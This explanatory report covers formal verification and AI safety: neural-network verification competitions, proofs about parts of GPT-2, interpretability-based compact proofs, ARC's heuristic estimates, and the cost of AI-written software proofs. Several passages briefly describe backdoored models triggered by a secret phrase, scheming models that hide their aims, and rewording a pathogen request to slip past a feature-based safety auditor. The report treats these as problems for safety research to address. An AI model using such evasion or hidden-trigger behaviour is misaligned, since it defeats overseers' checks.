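The ranges still widen when a neuron's input might be on either side of zero, because ReLU bends there. If the input can be anything from −1 to 1, a tool that works with straight lines has to allow outputs of up to 0.5 at input 0, where the true output is 0. Later layers can magnify that gap. The tool can remove it by treating "negative" and "not negative" as separate cases, but 50 such neurons could require 2⁵⁰ cases, or about a million billion. Branch and bound splits cases only where it has to and drops each one as soon as it is proved.

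### What the tools could prove in 2026

Researchers compare these tools in a yearly competition. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combined bound propagation with branch and bound. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

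The largest network was an image classifier with 138 million parameters (learned numbers), though some of its verification problems allowed only one pixel to change. Most of the others were far smaller. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, are particularly hard to verify. One benchmark's designers kept its two image-classifying transformers to about 70,000 parameters each.

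Many of the properties concerned local robustness, which means that no small change to one particular input changes the network's answer. Even this is hard to achieve. One network, trained to be provably robust, classified 57% of test images correctly. When each colour value could change by up to about 3% of its full range, a tool could prove that the answer stayed correct for only 35% of the images. A robustness proof for one photograph also doesn't apply to any other.

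Tools can prove broader properties when a network has only a few inputs with a clear meaning. One benchmark consists of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons and takes five numbers describing the aircraft's situation. In another, tools must prove that safety properties of control systems hold in every state within set limits, but those systems have at most six dimensions.

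The benchmark closest to a chatbot, safeNLP, has two small networks. One recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, and the other deals with medical questions. A much larger language model first converts each sentence into numbers. The tools then have to prove that the small network gives the right answer everywhere in a box of these numbers that contains all the known paraphrases of a sentence. Nobody has proved anything about the larger model, and if it places a new paraphrase outside the box, the proof doesn't cover that paraphrase.

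These tools also give weaker assurance than Rocq or Lean, because the competition does not require proofs that a small checker can verify. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring checkable proofs as a longer-term goal.

### Parts of language models

A natural robustness property for a language model is that replacing a word with a synonym does not change the next word it predicts. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) found that replacing a single word changed the prediction of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, 21% of the time. The property is therefore false for GPT-2 and cannot be proved, however easy proofs become to produce. It may also be the wrong property to require, because few synonyms mean exactly the same thing in every sentence, so some of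 those changes may have been reasonable.

Ladner and Althoff's own proofs are about interpretability, the study of how networks work internally. Researchers often study a layer by training a simpler network to imitate it. The simpler network has features that people can label, such as "cultivating a pathogen". A safety auditor might block a request when that feature is active. In one example, slightly rewording the request made features about workplace culture dominant instead, so the auditor would have let it through.

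Ladner and Althoff tested how far such imitations can be trusted by proving limits on how much they can differ from the real layer across a range of rewordings. They worked one layer at a time because the tools cannot yet handle a whole model. Training an imitation of one GPT-2 layer with verification in mind reduced the proved limit by about 90%, but still only two or three of the 20 most active features provably stayed among the top 20.

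Other results are similarly narrow. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves statements about attention in early layers of GPT-2, for small ranges of inputs. Attention is the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different tokens. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) verifies the part of a GPT-2-sized model that closes quotation marks, after simplifying the model and replacing some of its components with short programs. That result covers a fixed list of 1,280 prompts.

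*BlockCert* (2025) applies a theorem checked in Lean to TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. But the error figures used in the theorem were measured on test prompts, and the paper disclaims any guarantee for all inputs. Keles's advice to state exactly what has been proved is especially useful here, because Lean checked the theorem but not the measurements.

### Proofs based on understanding the network

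Bound propagation can work without anyone knowing what a network has learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues investigated whether knowing this makes proofs shorter. Gross and Agrawal later worked on the October proofs.

The team trained 151 tiny one-layer transformers, each with about 8,300 parameters, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. For each model, they wanted to prove that it is right on at least a certain fraction of all possible inputs, with that fraction as high as possible.

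There are only 64⁴, or 16,777,216, possible inputs, so a computer can try them all. This gives the exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92%, but takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. At the other extreme, an empty proof requires no computation and guarantees only that the accuracy is at least 0%.

To get something in between, the team worked out how the models do the task. A model pays more attention to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each increase of 1, and then copies the number it attends to most. The team used the models' structure to prove a shortcut. Suppose the input is 50, 12, 7, 31. The model must get it right if it gets right every list that ends in 31 and is made up of 50, 31 and at most one of 12 and 7. So the proof only has to check lists with up to three different numbers. Even shorter proofs replace parts of the model with simple approximations and assume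 the worst case for whatever the approximations leave out.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check lists with up to three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of combining worst cases | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points weaker. Across 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs generally relied on more understanding of the model. For proofs of the same length, the guarantee was stronger when the explanation matched the model more closely. Proofs can therefore also test explanations, as *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes. A mostly wrong explanation of a network won't lead to a short proof with a strong guarantee, even if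 it sounds plausible.

However, the theorem is about average accuracy, which is a poor measure of safety. A guarantee of 95.3% allows a model to be wrong on about 790,000 inputs and doesn't identify them. Suppose someone has trained a language model to behave well unless the prompt contains a secret phrase. The phrase might appear in fewer than one prompt in a billion, so even a guarantee of 99.9999% would not rule out this hidden behavior.

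### Why the method does not yet reach language models

Nobody can try every input to a language model. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so the number of possible 100-token prompts has 470 digits. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run the model, without looking inside it, may have to try them all in the worst case.

But the October proofs covered vastly more inputs, so the number of inputs is not the main obstacle. Those proofs were possible because programmers write code that treats many inputs alike, so one short invariant can cover every pass of a loop. A proof about a language model would need similar facts about its weights, and nobody knows such facts for most of what these models do.

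Gross and colleagues identify a related obstacle, which they call compounding structureless errors. An explanation of a network always leaves something out, and the remainder looks like noise. A proof has to assume that this noise combines in the worst possible way, unless someone can show that it doesn't. Suppose a network adds up 10,000 small errors, each either +1 or −1 at random. Most cancel, so the total is typically around 100, but the worst case is 10,000. In one of the team's attempts, the worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why noise doesn't build up from layer to layer.

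*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), a follow-up that Gross co-wrote, tackles the labour involved. It calls the need to write a proof by hand for each model and task the key bottleneck, and outlines how to generate proofs from a crosscoder instead. A crosscoder is a second network that describes activity across many layers of the first in terms of a shared set of features. The proof limits the error at each layer using the error at the layer before:

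> new error ≤ K × old error + t,

where K is the most that the layer can magnify an error and t is the new error it adds. If K is 2 and t is 0.01, the limit after 12 layers is about 41, or more than 4,000 times the error that any one layer adds. The method gives meaningful guarantees for single layers of a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, but not for the whole model. So even if a computer generated the proof at no cost, it would guarantee nothing about the stories.

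### Estimates that can be revised

If the worst case is far too pessimistic, researchers can try to estimate the typical case instead. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, has taken this approach. ARC describes its research as an attempt to combine interpretability with formal verification, but the resulting estimates lack the certainty of proof.

The idea comes from *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022). A heuristic argument treats quantities as unrelated until someone finds a reason to think otherwise. For the 10,000 errors, it would put the size of the total at around 100. If someone then noticed that the errors tend to have the same sign, the estimate would go up. A valid proof never needs this kind of revision, but a heuristic argument can give a useful answer when the only available proof does not.

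ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives an example of how this differs from ordinary sampling. Suppose we want to estimate what share of the numbers up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) have an even number of prime factors, and we check 100 of them and find that 60 do. Sampling would suggest about 60%. A heuristic argument starts at 50%, because there is no obvious reason for even or odd counts to be more common, and adjusts that estimate only for the 100 numbers we checked. The new estimate is about 50.0000009%.

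The caution seems excessive for prime factors, but it makes sense for an AI that might behave well only on the inputs people check. ARC therefore wants estimates that never assume unseen cases resemble seen ones. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) gives another reason to avoid sampling: it can take too many samples to see rare behaviour even once.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that this can work. Its method calculates the average value of each neuron in a layer, and how those values vary together, from the same statistics for the previous layer. This resembles bound propagation, but it tracks typical behaviour instead of extremes. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method estimated the average output without running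 the network on any inputs, and in some cases outperformed sampling by a factor of over 100. Its advantage was larger when estimating rarer events.

The weights in these networks were mostly random, though, and quantities are most likely to be unrelated in a random network. Training creates relationships between neurons, and these relationships make a model capable and possibly dangerous. To handle trained networks, ARC needs a way to find these relationships and correct its estimates for them. *A Mike's-Eye View* says that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of this.

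Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading it reveals nothing more than running it. If a model's weights were scrambled like this, nobody could find the structure by studying the finished network, even in principle. ARC proposes to watch training and record the structure as it forms.

ARC ultimately wants to train models to reduce their estimated chance of causing a catastrophe. Such training might find weights for which the estimate is low but the real chance is high. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises a more specific worry about scheming, in which a model hides its real aims until it can act on them. Scheming may contribute nothing to a model's performance in training, so an explanation of that performance might leave it out. In a later comment there, someone who has returned to ARC says that most of these questions now have much clearer answers,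 though not necessarily more comforting ones.

### What cheaper proof-writing changes

Making proofs easier to write does remove some of the work. Two researchers used Claude Code, mostly with Claude Opus 4.8, to build Vibecheck in two months. It came second in the 2026 competition, solving only 56 fewer problems than the winner, and Ladner and colleagues list no incorrect results for it. AI could also try many more explanations of a network than people can, and discard those that lead to weak guarantees.

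Optimists can add that developers can make networks easier to prove things about. Ladner and Althoff's training made proofs much tighter, and developers might similarly train models whose workings are easier to explain. A proof might also cover only a small network that guards a larger one. Tegmark prefers to deploy verified conventional programs instead of powerful networks, a preference repeated in the talk *Provably Safe AI*. This would work perfectly for the task that Gross and colleagues studied, since a one-line program can always pick the largest of four numbers. But nobody knows how to write a conventional program that can do most of what Claude does.

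The more ambitious hope is that large networks have explanations people haven't found. *Returning to ARC*, by the organisation's executive director, argues that trained networks differ from other computations only in being more complex. Mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained almost every surprising pattern they found in simpler systems. For large networks, though, anyone can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a certain kind of maths problem, but nobody can derive that rate from its weights. The director thinks an explanation very likely exists, but gives less than even odds that finding such explanations is practical.

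Sceptics can reply with good reason that an explanation could satisfy a scientist and still leave too much noise for a proof, as happened even with models of 8,300 parameters. People would also need a property worth proving. Unlike "picks the largest number", "never deceives the user" is hard to state, for the same reasons that harm is hard to define. ARC has this problem too. *A Mike's-Eye View* calls the question of what to align a model to the most neglected part of the agenda.

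For now, the sceptics are right about large language models. Claude could write a million lines of proof about one, but nobody knows what theorem to prove or which facts about the weights would make it provable. That could change if AI becomes as good at explaining networks as it is at proving theorems. The director of ARC estimates about a 10% chance that it will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. The director also thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a good chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

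## How much software can be proved, how soon and at what price

Nobody can yet prove much about what a large language model does, so for now proof can help with AI safety mainly by securing ordinary software. *Beyond Trusting Open Source Software* (Cascadian, 2026) counts about 37,000 source packages and 380 million lines of code in Debian, one version of Linux. In February 2026, Theorem calculated that landmark projects such as seL4 and CompCert produced a median of about 2,558 verified lines per person-year. At that rate, verifying Debian would take almost 150,000 person-years. Claude works far faster, but people disagree about whether proofs can cover enough important software before attackers have much better AI.

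### What one proof costs

Anthropic reports that a typical proof took hundreds of millions of tokens. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, lists Opus 5.5 at $20 per million tokens written, $4 per million read, and 20 cents per million reread from a temporary store. At those prices, 300 million tokens would cost $6,000 if Claude wrote them all and $60 if it only reread them. The real cost is probably nearer the lower figure, because an agent rereads its earlier work at nearly every step of a long task. If Claude wrote a tenth of the tokens and reread the rest, the proof would cost about $650.

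That doesn't include people's time. Anthropic's post has 15 authors, and if each spent a month on the project, they put in more than a person-year. Much of that time presumably went into the machine model and the conversion of fuzz tests, which later proofs can reuse.

Checking a finished proof takes between 30 minutes and several hours of processor time. Renting a processor core usually costs a few cents an hour, so almost anyone could afford to check a proof.

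Costs are also falling. On 36 small verification tasks, Opus 5.5 needed about 40% fewer tokens than Opus 5 to finish half of them. Its tokens are 20% cheaper, so the total cost is roughly half. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports a 40% saving on typical work, so most of the improvement is not specific to proofs. The test is weak evidence about proofs of 600,000 lines, because the tasks were small and Claude had to finish only half of them.

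Giving Claude's agents a shared workspace saved another 17%. Sharing could in principle save much more, because about nine-tenths of the cJSON proof concerns start-up code and C library functions. If all 239 binaries had the same shared code in the same proportion, proving it once would remove about 90% of the total proof text. But binaries use different library functions and have them at different addresses, so Claude would have to prove each function correct whatever its address before other proofs could use the result.

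### Why 1,600 lines can be cheaper than 23

Proof length used to be a reasonable guide to cost, because people wrote every line. The proofs about the CompCert compiler are 8 times as long as its code, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). The ratio is 23 for seL4 and about 1,600 for cJSON.

The last two figures are not directly comparable. The cJSON proof establishes much less, and its ratio divides the proof's length by cJSON's own 391 lines, excluding the C library.

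Human time is now a better measure. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes a study in which a person supervised an AI agent that wrote 77,700 lines of security software, including encryption algorithms and a messaging client, in Ada/SPARK, a language designed for verification. The paper reports that supervision cost 20 to 40 times less than verifying the code by hand, a far smaller saving than the 350-fold one Theorem estimated for its textbook translation. The proofs also missed several critical defects, so the paper combines proof with other checks, such as testing whether the new software can communicate with established programs. Those checks add to the price of verified software, even if the proofs cost almost nothing.

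### Theorem's projection

Theorem reports that the speed at which AI writes proofs doubled about every two months, across seven models from May to September 2026. It puts the cost of proofs for OpenSSL, an encryption library, at about $220,000, or about $14 for each of the nearly 16,000 packages that depend on it. Theorem projects that by the end of 2027, proofs could cover 95% of the machine code in the Nix software collection for about $134 million.

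At OpenSSL's price, $134 million would pay for only about 610 projects of that size, so the projection depends heavily on costs continuing to fall. If AI's speed doubles every two months, it becomes 64 times faster in a year and 128 times faster in the 14 months from late October 2026 to the end of 2027.

The table shows what happens if progress is slower. It assumes that costs fall in proportion to gains in speed and that nearly all the work happens at the end of 2027. On those assumptions, the same work would cost about $17 billion at October 2026 prices.

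| Time for speed to double | Speed-up in a year | Speed-up by the end of 2027 | Cost at the end of 2027 | When $134 million would be enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 64 times | 128 times | $134 million | End of 2027 |
| 4 months | 8 times | 11 times | $1.5 billion | Early 2029 |
| 6 months | 4 times | 5 times | $3.4 billion | Spring 2030 |

If Theorem spread the work over the whole period, the slower cases would cost less than this, but still several times the projected amount.

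The data are not enough to determine which row is right. Theorem observed roughly two doublings, a fourfold improvement, in the four months or so from May to September, and extended the trend over a period 3.5 times as long. Over that period, a small error in the measured improvement produces a large error in the forecast. If the true improvement was 2.5 times instead of four, speed was doubling about every three months. The speed-up by the end of 2027 would then be about 25 times, and the cost about $700 million.

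Costs can also fall only so far while proofs stay this long. At about ten tokens a line, a 600,000-line proof contains 6 million tokens. If a proof now takes 300 million tokens to produce, a 128-fold reduction would leave only 2.3 million, too few to write it out once. The projection therefore depends on shorter proofs, far more sharing between binaries, or much cheaper tokens.

All three are possible, and better proof tools should help with the first. Lean describes a test in which a tool must prove something about a program that repeats the same two steps many times. With Lean's standard framework, proof time grew faster than the program's length. With a new framework, it grew in proportion to the length, up to 1,000 repetitions. This is useful progress, but it is far from a 128-fold saving on real software.

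Theorem has a commercial interest in optimistic forecasts, because it says it is building AI "as capable at program verification as it is at writing Python". Its partner, Anthropic, sells the tokens used to generate the proofs. Theorem has also drawn trends from few points before. In February, it fitted a curve to four verification benchmarks and concluded that verified software engineering was advancing faster than expected. The October proofs suggest that Theorem was right about the direction of progress, but they don't confirm the rate.

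A doubling time of two months is possible but too uncertain to plan around yet. Even the slowest case in the table would cost $3.4 billion, which governments and large technology companies could afford if they thought the proofs worthwhile. There are more serious doubts about what they would get for the money.

### What the price leaves out

The projection is for the kind of proof Claude wrote in October, about single-threaded, statically linked programs on a modelled RISC-V computer. Most people would need proofs about x86 or ARM, which is probably the easiest gap to close. Leip writes that Zellic's x86 project began in mid-September 2026, and the team published its first proof of a complete run about six weeks later. The cryptography library that Verified Garbage (2026) announced in November has proofs for six instruction sets, including x86 and ARM. But old proofs don't carry over to a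 new machine model, so Claude would have to prove each binary again. If the proofs for x86 and ARM each cost as much as those for RISC-V, the Nix total would triple to about $400 million.

Dynamic linking is harder, because the code that runs depends on which libraries the user has installed. A program that uses ten libraries, each with five versions in circulation, could run in almost 10 million combinations. Proving each combination separately would be impractical, so each library would need a contract stating what callers must provide and what the library guarantees in return. For example, the contract for a function that copies n bytes into a buffer might require the buffer to have room for n bytes. Claude could prove once that the function is safe under that condition, but would then have to prove that every program meets the condition whenever it calls the function.

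This also affects the $14 figure for OpenSSL. Dividing the cost among 16,000 packages makes sense for finding bugs, since they all benefit when somebody fixes one. A guarantee is harder to share, because a proof that OpenSSL's test programs never crash doesn't cover a package that calls OpenSSL incorrectly. Each package would need its own proof that it calls OpenSSL correctly, at additional cost.

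Threads also add proof work that is hard to estimate. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's proof about xv6, which runs on several processor cores, suggests that AI can help with such code. But the proof has about 240 lines for each line of code, and xv6 is tiny compared with a web browser.

Stronger properties require people to decide what the software should do. Cryptography is an unusually easy case because published standards define most of the correct results. The Verified Garbage proofs show that the library's code computes the right answers and runs in constant time, meaning that its timing reveals nothing about secret keys. AI wrote the specifications, and people reviewed them. That is practical for a few dozen algorithms but would be a much larger job for tens of thousands of packages, most of which have no standard to compare with.

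Even 95% coverage might protect people less than it sounds, because attackers could concentrate on the remaining 5%, which in a collection as large as Debian would be about 19 million lines. The total amount of code also keeps growing. Kleppmann argues that AI makes verification cheaper but also creates a need for more of it, since people would otherwise have to review the code AI writes.

### The Rust standard library

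A contest to verify the standard library of the programming language Rust is a useful comparison because the library is large and changes often. It has roughly 34,000 functions and a new release every six weeks, according to the Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering*. The Rust Foundation and AWS started the contest in November 2024 to prove that the library is free of undefined behaviour, which includes memory errors. The organisers divided the work into challenges with cash rewards.

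In the first year, contributors wrote 725 harnesses for a verification tool called Kani and more than 50 proofs in another tool. A harness is a small program that calls the function being verified. Even if every harness and proof covered a different function, they would have reached only about 2% of the library. Growth in handwritten contracts levelled off around October 2025.

AWS then built Autoharness, which generates harnesses automatically and has Kani check each function on all possible inputs at once. It produced 16,748 harnesses, and Kani verified 11,970 of them. So the number of verified functions rose more than tenfold once a program wrote the statements to prove. The October project reached its scale in a similar way, by automatically converting fuzz tests into theorems.

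But Autoharness generated harnesses for only about half the library's functions, and Kani verified 71% of those, or roughly 35% of all functions. The rest are probably harder on average. Kani suits fairly simple code, while data structures with many pointers need a different kind of reasoning. Coverage can rise quickly and then slow down when the easy functions run out. Claude may get further than Kani did because it can write loop invariants and choose different proof methods, but Theorem assumes in its projection that Claude will verify almost all the difficult code too.

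The contest also shows that winning over maintainers takes time. The first year's proofs helped persuade Rust's language team to accept contracts as an experimental feature, and led the Rust project to make safety contracts for the library a formal goal. The organisers had to deal with only one well-organised project, but a plan to cover the Nix collection would involve thousands of projects, many of which depend on a few volunteers.

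### Patches that maintainers have to accept

Claude found hundreds of bugs in 123 libraries. Even if the total was only 200, that is about 1.6 per library, and at that rate Debian's 37,000 source packages would need about 60,000 patches. The real number could be higher, since fuzzing had already removed many bugs from these libraries, or lower, since many packages are small. If a maintainer needed two hours to review each patch, the reviews would take about 60 person-years. That is feasible overall, but the people who can do this work are spread across thousands of projects, and some packages have no active maintainer.

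astrangeattractor, in *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, lists the risk that nobody adopts verified code as one of three main obstacles, along with missing tools and high costs. The lower-risk projects that astrangeattractor recommends are widely used programs of under 200,000 lines, with a definite plan for adoption. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* similarly warns funders against simply paying for tokens to produce verified replacements for popular open-source software. Its author would rather see verification tools used on the systems people depend on for things like banking, energy and private messaging.

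The first $134 million seems better spent on widely used libraries whose maintainers have agreed to accept patches than on trying to cover 95% of all software. A proof about one such library will protect more people than proofs about a hundred packages that nobody updates.

### Keeping proofs up to date

Theorem's price also covers only one version of each program. If Claude had to redo a tenth of the work for each new OpenSSL release, each update to the proof would cost $22,000. Twelve releases a year would cost $264,000, more than the original proof.

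Proofs about binaries are especially vulnerable to change, because a new compiler or C library can alter a program even when its programmers have changed nothing. The binary that users run must also match the one in the theorem. Reproducible builds help with this, because anyone who starts with the same source code and tools gets exactly the same bytes. Cascadian reports that about 96% of Debian is reproducible, so in most cases people could confirm that they have the binary somebody proved.

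Proofs are also getting easier to maintain. Minor edits used to break automated proofs about whole programs, a problem that led Leonardo de Moura to start Lean. Lean's developers now report that the proofs for Microsoft's SymCrypt library adapt when programmers rewrite the code for particular processors. An engineer on the SymCrypt project says, "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." This is encouraging, but SymCrypt's programmers work closely with the people verifying it, which few projects can arrange.

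The safest practice is to recheck the proofs automatically whenever the code changes. Runtime Verification's *The risk of open source code* describes a project that keeps its proofs alongside its code and rechecks them this way. Programmers then learn immediately when a proof no longer applies, although a person or an AI still has to repair it.

### AI companies' own software

AI companies can easily afford these prices, but their software is hard to prove correct. It changes daily, runs many threads across thousands of computers, and relies on GPUs, which the October machine model did not include. Fonseca mentions efforts to formalise GPU code, but they began only recently.

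Rechecking proofs every day would be cheap. If a company made 200 changes a day and rechecking each one took three hours of processor time, the 600 hours might cost $30. The company could divide the work among many processors to get results within minutes. Repairing proofs after a change takes longer. When Kaashoek and Zeldovich changed xv6, an agent took several hours to repair the affected proofs. A company that changes its code every few minutes would have dozens of new versions by then, so the proved version would always be behind the one in use.

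A company can avoid much of this by proving the parts that change slowly and confining the rest. For example, the program that isolates AI agents from the company's other systems might need a new version only once a month, while the tools inside it change every hour. The company could refuse to install any version of the isolating program that lacks a valid proof. It would also need a rule for emergencies. If someone discovers an attack that the proof did not cover, waiting hours for a new proof could be more dangerous than installing an unproved fix.
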